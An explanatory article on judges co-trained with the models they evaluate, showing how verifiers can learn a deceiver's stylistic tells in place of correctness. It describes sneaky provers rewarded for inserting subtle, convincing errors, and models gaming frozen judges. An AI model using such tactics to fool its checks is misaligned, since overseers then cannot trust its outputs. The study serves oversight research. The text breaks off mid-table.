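# Co-trained judges that learn an opponent's tells instead of tracking truth

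## Judges that are trained together with the models they judge

In machine learning, a judge is a model or person that decides whether to accept an answer, argument or sample that another model produced. Developers use judges because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. For example, a small model that cannot solve a maths problem may still spot the bad step in a larger model's solution. Developers can also use the verdicts to train the larger model to write things the judge accepts.

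A co-trained judge goes on learning while this happens. Its developers update it on the outputs of one particular opponent, and over the same period they train that opponent to get past it. If all goes well, the judge gets better at separating true from false as the opponent gets better at blurring the difference. But the judge may instead get better at recognising the opponent. It can then reject almost every falsehood from a deceiver it knows and accept the same falsehoods from a deceiver that writes differently. ("Deceiver" is only shorthand here for a model that earns reward when the judge accepts something false or fake. It implies nothing about intentions.)

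### Three kinds of judge

The best-known co-trained judge comes from image generation. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other, an arrangement now known as a GAN. The generator turns random noise into samples, such as pictures of handwritten digits. The discriminator receives some of these samples and some real images, and outputs for each one the probability that it is real. Their own comparison is with counterfeiters and police. The whole game fits in one formula:

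$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $D(x)$ is the discriminator's probability that $x$ is real, and $G(z)$ is the sample the generator makes from noise $z$. The sum is high when the discriminator assigns high probabilities to real images and low ones to generated images. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the sum and the generator to lower it.

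In a prover-verifier game, the judge is called a verifier and decides whether an answer is right. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) pairs a verifier, trained to answer correctly, with a more powerful prover, trained to persuade the verifier of one fixed answer whether or not it is correct. One of the tasks asks whether an image contains a blue plus sign, and the prover always argues for "yes". After training, if there is a plus sign, the prover sends its coordinates and the verifier accepts. If there is none, the prover sends the coordinates of the most plus-like patch it can find, and the verifier rejects it.

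Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) applied the idea to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. Their prover writes solutions to school maths problems in one of two roles. It is rewarded for convincing the verifier of a correct answer in the helpful role, and of an incorrect answer in the sneaky role. The verifier, usually a much smaller model, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.

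In debate, two models argue before a judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum version in which both debaters see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human reads the exchange and picks the winner. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and one debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The Alaska side argues that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali side replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess only that last point, rather than everything about both destinations. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which the paper treats as an empirical question for each setting. The paper also expected human time to run short, and suggested training models to predict the human's verdicts and replace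 most of them. Much of the later work uses a language model as the judge.

### The co-training loop

For all their differences, the three arrangements can run on the same loop:

1. The deceiver produces a batch of outputs.
2. The developers attach labels to these outputs, usually together with some honest or real ones, and fit the judge to the labels.
3. They train the deceiver against the updated judge.
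4. They go back to step 1 with the new deceiver.

Methods differ in how often they switch between training the judge and training the model it judges. Goodfellow and colleagues alternated single updates to the discriminator and the generator. Kirchner and colleagues used long rounds, in which they fitted a verifier to solutions from the provers so far and then trained the prover against it.

Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* gives pseudo-code for training a debater and a judge together. A model built on Anthropic's Claude 2 reads a long passage and writes two arguments, one for each possible answer to a question about it. The judge sees the question and the arguments but not the passage. Each argument earns a reward equal to the judge's score for its answer minus the score for the other answer, and on some questions the judge also gets an update towards the correct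 answer. After 50 steps, the judge's accuracy on held-out questions had risen from 73.1% to 77.7%. A "blind" judge trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments went from 67.2% to 67.0%, so the gain seems to come from the arguments. However, the held-out test used the same debater the judge had trained with.

Most debate research leaves out step 2. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, a progress report on training debaters for competition maths, says that debate training updates only the debaters, so researchers typically think of the judge as fixed.

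Some judges are trained only partly with the models they judge. *Beyond Risk Cues* (2026), on detecting scam videos, describes a judge trained on a mix of debates from a teacher model and debates from the kind of learned debater it will later work with. The mix is used because the teacher's arguments alone might differ too much from the learned debater's. To keep the debater from writing about videos it has already trained on, the developers split the training set in two and have a debater trained on one half write the debates for the other. This is a sensible way to raise accuracy with that debater, but it also fits the judge more closely to how that debater argues and leaves open how well the judge would do with a different one.

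The theory of prover-verifier games shows where the loop falls short. Anil and colleagues use two properties from the study of interactive proofs. A verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it of "yes" when "yes" is the right answer, and sound if no prover can convince it of "yes" when the right answer is "no". They compare eight versions of the game, which differ in who commits to a strategy first and in when the players learn the problem.

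If the verifier commits to a rule before the problem is given, the players are in equilibrium exactly when the protocol is complete and sound, because the verifier must choose a rule that works against any prover's best reply. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information about the answer, which Anil and colleagues call "flooding the zone".

Step 2 of the loop is much weaker than the verifier-first game because it fits the judge to outputs that one prover, or a handful of its earlier versions, has already produced. Soundness must hold for every prover, but the training loss averages only over the provers in the data, so a rule that works only on those provers gets the same low loss as one that works on all of them. Kirchner and colleagues prove a similar equilibrium result for their own game, but they note that training neural networks isn't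 guaranteed to find such an equilibrium efficiently.

Co-training doesn't always fail. Anil and colleagues tested their verifiers by freezing them and then optimising the prover's messages directly against them, and the verification protocol still worked. Verifiers that had trained alongside fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive. Training against an adversary therefore made the verifiers more robust, though only two small algorithmic tasks were tested. In the plus-sign task, the verifier can also check the prover's claim by looking at the right patch, whereas most judges of long arguments can't check claims so directly.

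### Source labels and correctness labels

What the judge learns in step 2 depends on the labels. In a prover-verifier game the label records whether something is correct. Anil and colleagues write the two players' losses as

$$\mathcal{L}_v = \mathbb{E}[-\log p_v(y \mid x, z)], \qquad \mathcal{L}_p = \mathbb{E}[-\log p_v(y' \mid x, z)]$$

where $x$ is the problem, $z$ is the prover's message and $p_v$ is the probability that the verifier gives to an answer. The two expressions differ in a single symbol. The verifier's target $y$ is the true answer, and the prover's target $y'$ is whatever answer it has to defend. The verifier of Kirchner and colleagues learns from whether a solution's final answer matches the known one. Radhakrishnan's debate judge learns from the correct answer choice. In the original debate proposal the stand-in judge learns from human verdicts, which are correctness labels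 only to the extent that the humans get it right.

A GAN discriminator gets no such information. Its label records where a sample came from, the training data or the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues show that for a fixed generator the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ and $p_g(x)$ are the probabilities that the data and the generator assign to $x$. Nothing else enters into it. If the generator leaves a faint grid pattern in its images, a discriminator that rejects images with the grid is doing its job perfectly. For a discriminator, recognising the source is the task itself. For a verifier it is a shortcut.

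This limits what can be learned from GAN research about judges of truth. The research can show which traces of a source a network picks up, how those traces shift as the generator learns, and whether they carry over to other generators. These findings apply to a verifier that has learned to recognise its prover instead of judging correctness, because it has in effect become a discriminator. GAN research cannot show that a verifier will change in this way, since no discriminator was trained on correctness labels.

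In *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) ran tournaments between generators and discriminators from different training runs on images of house numbers. They found that discriminators could successfully judge samples from generators they had never trained against, including one that did not come from a GAN. This is encouraging evidence of transfer, but most of the contestants were close variants of one another, and Olsson and colleagues say they have no theory of when transfer should work. The discriminators had learned something that several generators have in common, but this leaves open whether a verifier's ability to judge correctness would transfer in the same way.

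The two games also end differently. If a GAN's training succeeds completely, the generator's samples follow the same distribution as the data, and the best discriminator outputs ½ for everything. There is nothing left to detect, and nothing wrong with the samples. A wrong solution to a maths problem, however, is still wrong even if it reads exactly like a right one, so a verifier would still need to tell them apart.

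### Why developers update a judge at all

One response to these risks is to freeze the judge, keeping its weights fixed while the other models train. A frozen judge cannot learn its opponent's habits, but it also cannot learn to correct its own mistakes. Every judge makes some mistakes, and training pushes the other model towards outputs that the judge wrongly rewards. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a maths model against a frozen judge alone, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

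Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that even a judge who errs only occasionally can leave the learner far from the right answer. Debate alone does not solve the problem, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) lists judge exploitation as an open challenge for debate training.

The obvious repair is for developers to update the judge by collecting the outputs that fooled it, labeling them correctly and training the judge on them. Kenton and colleagues mention online updating of the reward model as one alternative to their own remedy, debate, but they think debate is more likely to keep working as models grow more capable.

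Training the judge together with the model can cause a new failure that is easy to confuse with the one it was meant to fix. A frozen judge has errors from the start, and the deceiver drifts towards them. The judge's accuracy against the current opponent falls, and anyone with a set of known answers can measure the drop. With a co-trained judge, the update may teach the wrong feature, so that the judge rejects the falsehoods that used to fool it by relying on some habit of the model that wrote them. Accuracy against the current opponent then looks excellent and may improve from round to round. The problem shows up only when the judge faces a different deceiver or the old one drops the habit.

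### Tells

The term "tell" comes from poker, where it means a mannerism that gives away a bluff. For example, an accounts clerk might keep receiving forged invoices from a fraudster who always misspells "received". The clerk notices, starts rejecting any invoice with the misspelling, and catches every forgery for a year. Then a second fraudster who can spell sends a forged invoice, and the clerk pays it. The clerk also fails to pay an honest supplier who makes the same spelling mistake.

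The misspelling identified the sender, and it predicted forgery only because this sender was a forger. If the clerk had checked the order book and found that nobody had ordered the goods, that would have been evidence against the invoice itself, and the same check would have worked just as well on the second fraudster.

The distinction can be put a little more exactly. Let $F$ mean that an output is false, let $S$ be its source (who produced it, or in what role), and let $T$ be some feature of the output. The feature is a pure tell if it predicts falsehood on its own but adds nothing once the source is known:

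$$P(F \mid T) \neq P(F) \quad \text{but} \quad P(F \mid T, S) = P(F \mid S)$$

Among the first fraudster's invoices the misspelling distinguishes nothing, since they all have it. The missing order remains informative whoever sent the invoice.

A feature can be both typical of one prover and real evidence that a solution is wrong. For example, a sneaky prover might favour one particular arithmetic slip. A judge that learns to catch that slip has learned something true about correctness, since the slip makes a solution wrong no matter who commits it. The judge may still miss other errors from other provers, but that is because its training was narrow, not because it learned a tell.

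The words "in what role" in the definition matter because the deceiver and the honest speaker are often the same model. In Radhakrishnan's experiment, one model writes both arguments in every debate, so knowing which model wrote them doesn't help the judge. The only tell could be a difference in how that model writes when it defends the wrong answer, such as vaguer openings or more insistence. Kirchner and colleagues also used one language model with two prompts. They warn that a verifier trained on correctness may not learn a general way to predict it if another attribute of the solutions correlates with correctness and is easier to learn.

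## Why high accuracy against one opponent can come from reading style

The correlation that Kirchner and colleagues warn about can mislead a judge even when the other attribute is no easier to learn than correctness. A judge with unlimited computing power that found every feature equally easy to learn would still follow a tell whenever the tell predicted falsehood better than the available evidence did. By the standard of its training data, it would be right to do so. A small example with invented numbers shows this using only Bayes' rule.

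### The best verdict on the training data

Write $F$ for "this answer is false" and $x$ for whatever the judge can see of the answer. In its odds form, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(F \mid x)}{P(\text{not } F \mid x)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not } F)} \times \frac{P(x \mid F)}{P(x \mid \text{not } F)}$$

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more often $x$ appears in false answers than in true ones. To be right as often as possible, the judge should reject the answer when the left-hand side is greater than 1. If half of the training answers are false, the prior odds are 1 and the verdict depends only on the likelihood ratio. The ratio doesn't depend on why $x$ is more common in false answers, so an arithmetic error and a favorite phrase enter the formula in the same way.

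Suppose a prover writes half of its answers in the helpful role, where 95% are correct, and half in the sneaky role, where 95% are incorrect. The judge can use two features. One is a tell, say the phrase "it is easy to see that", which appears in 98% of sneaky answers and 2% of helpful ones, whether or not the answer is correct. The other is a check for correctness, such as redoing the arithmetic, which flags 80% of incorrect answers and 10% of correct ones, whichever role they came from.

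Of the false answers, 95% come from the sneaky role and 5% from the helpful role, and for the true answers it is the other way round. So the tell $T$ appears with these probabilities:

$$P(T \mid F) = 0.95 \times 0.98 + 0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.932$$
$$P(T \mid \text{not } F) = 0.05 \times 0.98 + 0.95 \times 0.02 = 0.068$$

The ratio for the tell is about 13.7, and by symmetry its absence counts just as strongly in favour of the answer. A judge that uses only the tell gets 93.2% of verdicts right. A flag from the check has a ratio of 0.8/0.1 = 8, and no flag has a ratio of 0.2/0.9, or 1/4.5. A judge that uses only the check gets 85% right.

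Among answers of equal correctness, the tell and the check are independent, so the judge can multiply their ratios:

| Tell | Check | Share of answers | Combined ratio | Probability of falsehood | Best verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | flags an error | 37.6% | 110 | 99.1% | reject |
| present | no flag | 12.4% | 3.0 | 75.3% | reject |
| absent | flags an error | 7.4% | 0.58 | 36.9% | accept |
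| absent | no flag | 42.6% | 0.016 | 1.6% | accept |

The best verdict matches the tell in every row, even when the check disagrees with it. Knowing the result of the check therefore never changes the optimal judge's verdict, and accuracy stays at 93.2%.

Now the judge faces a new deceiver that writes only false answers and uses the phrase in 2% of them. The judge accepts 98% of these answers, including those in which the check found an error. A judge that used only the check would accept 20%, even though it scored eight points lower in training. Testing on held-out problems would not have revealed this weakness, because the judge also scores 93.2% on new problems from the same prover.

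The judge's mistakes were visible in the training data, but only in a small part of it. Role-misaligned answers, meaning incorrect helpful ones and correct sneaky ones, make up 5% of the total, and relying on the tell gives the wrong verdict on 98% of them.

The result depends on the numbers. A judge can learn at most the prover's role from a tell, so the tell's ratio here cannot exceed 0.95/0.05 = 19, and that ceiling would be lower if the provers broke role more often in the training set. A check that flagged errors with a ratio above 13.7 would override a missing tell. However, the check is likely to be weak on work that the judge could not have produced itself, which is where developers most want a judge. If the problems get harder and the check flags only 60% of incorrect answers and 20% of correct ones, its ratio falls from 8 to 3, while the tell's ratio stays at 13.7 because recognising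 a phrase takes no mathematics.

The verdicts also leave out some of the information in the table. An answer without the tell has a 1.6% chance of being false if it passes the check and a 36.9% chance if the check flags it. If developers rejected every answer with more than a 30% chance of being false, they would accept only 19.6% of the new deceiver's answers. The drawbacks would be modest, with training accuracy falling from 93.2% to 91.3% and the share of correct answers rejected rising from 7% to 16%. But this only works if the judge has learned the check, and a trained network may not have.

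### Shortcuts and simplicity

In shortcut learning, a network solves its training task with a feature that stops working elsewhere. For example, a classifier may tell water birds from land birds by the background of the photograph. Some of this reliance on the background follows from the arithmetic above, because an optimal classifier may rely on both the shortcut and the real feature when the two are correlated. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) makes this point, and therefore defines shortcut bias as a model's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's reliance on it.

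Hermann and colleagues generated data from two hidden features, a core feature that matched the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that was at most equally predictive. They then varied how available the shortcut was, for example by scaling up its signal in the input. When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive. In one such case, the bias toward the shortcut was 0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1. Deeper networks showed more bias, and linear models showed little.

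An experiment with pictures gave the same result. Each image held a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label, and the network relied more on whichever object took up more pixels. Something similar may well hold for text, since style appears in every sentence of a solution while the error may be in a single line.

In the worked example, the tell was the better predictor, so following it was optimal. These results suggest that a network might follow a tell even when the check is more accurate.

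Other experiments suggest that the preference for simple features is close to absolute. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), networks trained on data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each perfectly predictive. Randomising all 249 complex features left performance intact, while randomising the simple one reduced it to chance. The networks had enough data and capacity to learn the complex features, so the cause seems to be simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple functions first. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) found that networks choose among equally valid cues in a fairly regular order, with colour ahead of orientation. It explains this order by arguing that far more weight settings implement a simple cue than a complicated one.

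How much data would it take to overcome this? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training labels. It then picks the predictor $p$ with the lowest total cost:

$$\text{cost}(p) = L(p) + N \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p^*_x \,\|\, p_x\right)$$

$L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor, $N$ is the number of training examples, and the last term is the average number of extra bits per label from using $p$ instead of the true probabilities $p^*$. The first term dominates when there is little data, which favours simple rules, but with enough data the theory favours accurate rules however complicated they are. Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits with added misleading colours and watermarks, and report that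 networks switched between features much as the theory predicts.

In the worked example, the formula gives 1 bit per label for a judge with neither feature, 0.60 with the check alone, 0.36 with the tell alone, and 0.25 with both. So for a judge that already has the tell, learning the check saves only 0.11 bits per answer. If the check takes 10,000 extra bits to describe, including it shortens the total description only after about 90,000 answers. With fewer answers, the best compressor uses only the tell, and lowering the rejection threshold would achieve nothing. With more, it uses both features, but its verdicts at the usual threshold stay the same.

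Marty and colleagues identify a case in which more data stops a model from relying on a shortcut, but the robust feature must be more predictive than the shortcut. Here the tell is both simpler and more predictive than the check, so no amount of data favors using the check alone.

More data can even make things worse. The most accurate predictor on mixed data works out which source an input came from and then applies what it knows about that source:

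$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_e p(y \mid x, e)\, p(e \mid x)$$

In the study by Marty and colleagues, $e$ is an "environment"; in a prover-verifier game, it would be the prover or its role. If the marks that identify the source are intricate, as the watermarks were, a learner with limited data ignores them and relies on the robust feature. With enough data, it can memorise them. A judge that trains for longer against one prover may therefore pick up tells that were too subtle for it at first.

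Researchers disagree about how avoidable shortcut learning is. Hermann and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that nonlinear networks inevitably have a shortcut bias, though their proofs cover only two-layer networks under simplifying assumptions. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) replaced the standard activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit, with learned ones. Each training image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, and both halves predicted the label. To show which half a network relied on, one test set had labels that only the digit predicted, and another had labels that only the photograph predicted. The learned activation functions could steer the network towards either half. They did not eliminate shortcut learning, but the experiment shows that the feature a network relies on depends on design choices. It is less clear how a developer would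 make such a choice for a language model, where style and correctness are not separate parts of the input.

Limited capacity also makes a judge more likely to rely on style. In the worked example, a judge that couldn't carry out the check would still score 93.2%. Accuracy against the training opponent therefore cannot show whether a judge understands the mathematics but overrules it in favor of style, or never understood it.

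### How recognisable language models are

The example assumed a tell that identifies the role 98% of the time. One stock phrase probably wouldn't be that reliable, but a judge can combine thousands of small habits, and language models have many.

The most direct evidence comes from *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* by Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025). They gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 and collected 11,000 texts from each. They then fine-tuned a text-embedding model on 10,000 texts from each source to identify which model wrote a text. It was right on 97.1% of the remaining texts, compared with 20% for random guessing.

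Sun and colleagues then removed information from the texts to see what the classifier had been using. After they stripped punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words into random order, a classifier still reached 88.9% accuracy. A shuffled solution contains no argument, so that classifier was not relying on the quality of the reasoning. Plain logistic regression on the frequencies of single words and word pairs reached 85.5%. When another model paraphrased every text, accuracy was still 91.4%.

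These models date from 2024, but newer ones are recognisable too. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues used logistic regression to identify which of eight models, each from a different family, had written a text. It was right 81.4% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. After they paraphrased each text in full, trimmed its beginning and end, and removed formatting, capitals and punctuation, the classifier was still right 55.9% of the time. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026), a small fine-tuned model identified which LLM had written each of a set of political analyses, all written under assigned roles. On held-out texts, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, ranged from about 0.95 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 1.00 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

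Modarres and colleagues found that accuracy depends heavily on how much freedom the task leaves, from 95% for arguments and advice to 39% for combining supplied notes and 36% for rewriting a given passage. In *Beyond Via* (2026), a study of language models in academic papers, several models polished abstracts. A classifier told pairs of models apart with 80–90% accuracy but reached only about 60% in a four-way test. The paper also suggests that differences between models may be narrowing. A school maths solution is probably closer to a polished abstract than to a piece of advice, so a prover may be harder to identify by its style.

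A more serious limit is that most of this work compares different models, while the helpful and sneaky provers in Kirchner and colleagues' work share one set of weights. Sun and colleagues found that one model's outputs under different sampling settings were nearly indistinguishable, with at best 59.6% accuracy in a two-way test. Four sizes of the same model family could be told apart only 59.8% of the time. But the two prover roles differ by more than a sampling setting, since they have different instructions and are rewarded for opposite things.

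Modarres and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on maths problems with LoRA, a method that adds a small update to fixed weights, and then scaled the update up in steps. The stronger the update, the easier it was to tell the adapted model from the original, although models at neighbouring steps were often hard to tell apart. These results make it plausible that two roles of one model could diverge widely, though the study did not measure this.

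All of these classifiers were also trained on source labels, whereas a verifier is trained on correctness labels. This makes little difference in the worked example, because the labels "incorrect" and "sneaky" agree on 95% of the answers. The verifier is in effect learning to classify sources from labels that are wrong 5% of the time.

### Will the deceiver drop its tell?

The problem may well correct itself, because a sneaky prover gets no reward for answers containing a phrase the judge rejects. In the example, 2% of sneaky answers lack the phrase, and the judge accepts all of them. Reinforcement learning will push the prover to write more of them. Once it uses the phrase as rarely in the sneaky role as in the helpful one, the tell has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is useless. When the developers next update the judge, the check is the only informative feature left.

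The developers would see a decline because the judge's measured accuracy falls from 93.2% to 85%, even though the share of false answers it accepts from the new deceiver falls from 98% to 20%.

The equilibrium theorem of Kirchner and colleagues can be read as an ideal version of this argument. It assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions, that it always finds its best response to the verifier, and that the verifier chooses its strategy to account for that response. Such a prover would never keep a habit that lowered its reward. Kirchner and colleagues point out that language models can represent only some of these functions. In practice, they require soundness only against provers from the same model family as the helpful one, so the guarantee doesn't cover deceptive provers from other families.

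Outside the theorem, the argument works only if the prover sometimes produces false answers without the tell. If the phrase appeared in every sneaky answer, there would be no successful samples to reinforce. The reward must also be lower for answers that contain the tell, which is not guaranteed. Kirchner and colleagues found that the two roles became hard to distinguish under one prover reward but stayed easy under another.

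The judge must also be able to check solutions without relying on a tell. Kirchner and colleagues tried a verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, and training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were not very legible. They suspect that verification may be impossible for a model that limited, though they can't rule out badly chosen training settings. If a judge that can't verify solutions loses its tell, its accuracy drops to chance, and the next update will favour any other tell it can find.

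The weakest assumption is probably that no new tell replaces the old one. A model's style consists of many small signals, and Modarres and colleagues found in their experiments that removing the obvious ones left plenty of others. A deceiver might drop its stock phrase and become recognisable by its sentence length, then fix that and become recognisable by its choice of verbs. The judge would score well after every update, and the check might never become the best predictor available.

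A related worry comes from adversarial imitation learning, where a model learns to copy an expert's behaviour by fooling a discriminator. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) notes that the discriminator estimates a ratio of two probabilities, and will use irrelevant features if they make the ratio easier to estimate. The model being trained then optimises for those features. The paper compares this to a camera operator who takes direction from a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. If the classifier relies on the scenery, the operator may end up filming scenery with no animal in it. Similarly, training a deceiver against a judge that relies on a tell will change the deceiver, but it need not make the judge's decisions track the truth any better.

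A deceiver can also lose its tell without any training, so the judge gets no chance to adapt. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) had one language model take over a conversation from another and found that the second model drifted towards the first model's style. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took over from Claude Sonnet 5.5, a text classifier's rate of recognising that the author was no longer Claude fell from 97% to 72%. Tian traced the effect to imitation of style by rewriting the earlier turns in a third model's style, which pulled the second model towards the third instead. Retraining the classifier on such handovers raised detection of DeepSeek to 83%, but detection of MiniMax M3, a model the classifier was not trained on, stayed at 55%.

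## What happened when OpenAI trained verifiers against a sneaky prover

Kirchner and colleagues have come closest to showing whether real verifiers learn a prover's role instead of checking its work. They trained language models as verifiers over several rounds, measured how easily a classifier could tell the helpful role from the sneaky one, and attacked the verifiers with newly trained provers. They also compared two rewards for the prover. The verifiers grew more robust under the reward where the roles became hard to tell apart, and made uneven progress under the one where the roles stayed distinct.

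### One round of training

The provers and verifiers are all from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier is about a thousandth of the prover's size. The problems are grade-school word problems with known numerical answers, and Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 synthetic examples. They trained verifiers on one half of the problems and provers on the other.

The prover has one prompt for each of its two roles, and both include instructions to give a detailed explanation and then an answer. The sneaky prompt has an extra paragraph with instructions to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid, and a warning that the prover will get negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious.

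Kirchner and colleagues begin each round by training a new verifier, from the same starting weights, on solutions from earlier provers. In round 0, all the solutions come from a base prover that has seen a few worked examples and has no assigned role. In later rounds, solutions from newer provers replace some of the older ones, so the number per problem stays the same. Because no weights carry over between rounds, a verifier learns about past opponents only from this mixture, which is a form of replay.

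The verifier gives each solution $z$ to a problem $x$ a score $V(x,z)$. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,z_1,\,z_2}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(s \cdot (V(x,z_1) - V(x,z_2))\big)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\,z}\big[V(x,z)^2\big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The sign $s$ is $+1$ if only $z_1$ is correct, $-1$ if only $z_2$ is correct, and 0 if they are equally correct. The loss is small when the correct solution in a pair gets a much higher score than the incorrect one. The second term keeps scores close to zero. The prover's role doesn't appear anywhere in the formula.

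Kirchner and colleagues then train the prover, which also restarts from its original weights, against the new verifier by reinforcement learning. They assign it the helpful or sneaky role at random, with equal probability. In the main experiment, they stop once the sneaky role's incorrect solutions score as high as the helpful role's correct ones, and add the new solutions to the next verifier's training data. According to OpenAI's summary, an exploit that fooled one verifier no longer convinces the next, so the prover has to find a different strategy each round.

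Kirchner and colleagues aim for completeness and soundness. Their definition of completeness is stricter than that of Anil and colleagues because it also requires the helpful prover to solve every problem correctly. In practice, they look for approximate versions of both properties. The helpful prover should usually be right, and the verifier should usually accept its solutions but rarely accept incorrect ones from provers with a limited amount of adversarial training.

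### Two rewards for the prover

Kirchner and colleagues call the reward that worked better signed relative convincingness (SRC). The prover writes a batch of solutions to one problem in one role. Subtracting the batch's mean score from each solution's score gives $V'$, and the reward is

$$R_{\text{SRC}} = \begin{cases} +V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution is role-aligned} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution is role-misaligned} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \leq 0 \end{cases}$$

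A solution is role-aligned if it is correct and comes from the helpful role, or incorrect and comes from the sneaky role. The other reward is correctness-gated convincingness (CGC):

$$R_{\text{CGC}} = \begin{cases} V & \text{if the solution is role-aligned} \\ -2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The value −2 is lower than almost any score the verifier gives in practice.

An example with invented scores shows how the two rewards differ. Suppose the sneaky role writes four solutions to one problem, with a mean score of 0.8:

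| Sneaky solution | Score $V$ | $V'$ | SRC reward | CGC reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct and polished | 1.4 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −2 |
| correct and plain | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −2 |
| incorrect, with a subtle flaw | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| incorrect and garbled | −0.4 | −1.2 | −1 | −0.4 |

The subtle flaw earns the most under both rewards. The garbled solution earns the least under SRC, but under CGC it ranks second, above the batch's average reward of −0.8. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce whatever earns more than expected, so CGC encourages garbled solutions as long as many of the sneaky role's answers are still correct. The sneaky prover gains reward fastest by first being wrong in whatever way is easiest, and only later becoming convincing. Under SRC, a wrong solution earns a positive reward only if it scores above its batch's average. Early in training, that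 batch still contains many ordinary correct solutions, so the wrong ones have to resemble them.

This fits what Kirchner and colleagues observed. Under CGC, the sneaky prover's accuracy dropped quickly, and its solutions became convincing more slowly than under SRC. They suspect that the two roles quickly settled into distinct styles, so the verifier could tell them apart by obvious clues that didn't help it learn about correctness.

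The equilibrium theorem in the paper assumes that any role-aligned solution earns more than any role-misaligned one. CGC satisfies this condition, apart from a difference in the range of scores, but SRC doesn't, since in the table a plain correct solution from the sneaky role earns −0.2 and a garbled incorrect one earns −1. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately broke the condition by using SRC so that the prover would put being convincing first, and found that this helped training converge.

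### Why balanced data still links role to correctness

Kirchner and colleagues balance the verifier's data so that each earlier prover contributes equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. This doesn't prevent the verifier from learning to recognize the prover's role.

Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that 95% of helpful solutions are correct and 95% of sneaky ones are incorrect. If the developers collect 1,000 solutions from each role, they have 950 correct and 50 incorrect helpful solutions, and 50 correct and 950 incorrect sneaky ones. The combined data are already balanced, with 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect solutions, but the role still predicts correctness 95% of the time.

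Balancing sets the overall share of incorrect solutions to one half but doesn't change how they are divided between the roles. To break the link between role and correctness, developers would need equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions within each role. Here they could keep 100 solutions from each role and discard the other 1,800, or sample many more until they had enough role-misaligned answers.

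The pairwise loss doesn't solve the problem either. If the verifier compares a random correct solution with a random incorrect one, the correct one is helpful and the incorrect one is sneaky in 90.25% of pairs. A verifier that scores the helpful role higher gets all of these right. In another 9.5%, both solutions come from the same role, so knowing the role doesn't help. In the remaining 0.25%, the correct solution is sneaky and the incorrect one is helpful, so scoring by role gives the wrong answer.

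However, the mixture also contains solutions from the base prover, which has no helpful or sneaky role. From pairs of these, the verifier can learn about correctness but not how helpful solutions differ from sneaky ones. This probably gives it some protection, although the base prover's share of the mixture shrinks as newer provers are added.

Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that in every round after the first, the correctness of solutions in the verifier's data correlates strongly with the role that produced them.

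### How easily a small classifier could tell the roles apart

In an appendix, Kirchner and colleagues measured how different the helpful and sneaky roles' solutions look. They took a snapshot of the prover every 400 training steps and, for each one, trained a very small classifier to predict which role had written a solution. Each classifier had a small dataset with equal numbers of helpful and sneaky solutions.

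They report the result as an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If the classifier sees one random solution from each role, the AUC is the probability that it gives the higher "sneaky" score to the sneaky one. A classifier that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every pair correctly has 1.

| Reward | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| SRC | AUC close to 1 by the end | close to 0.5 throughout |
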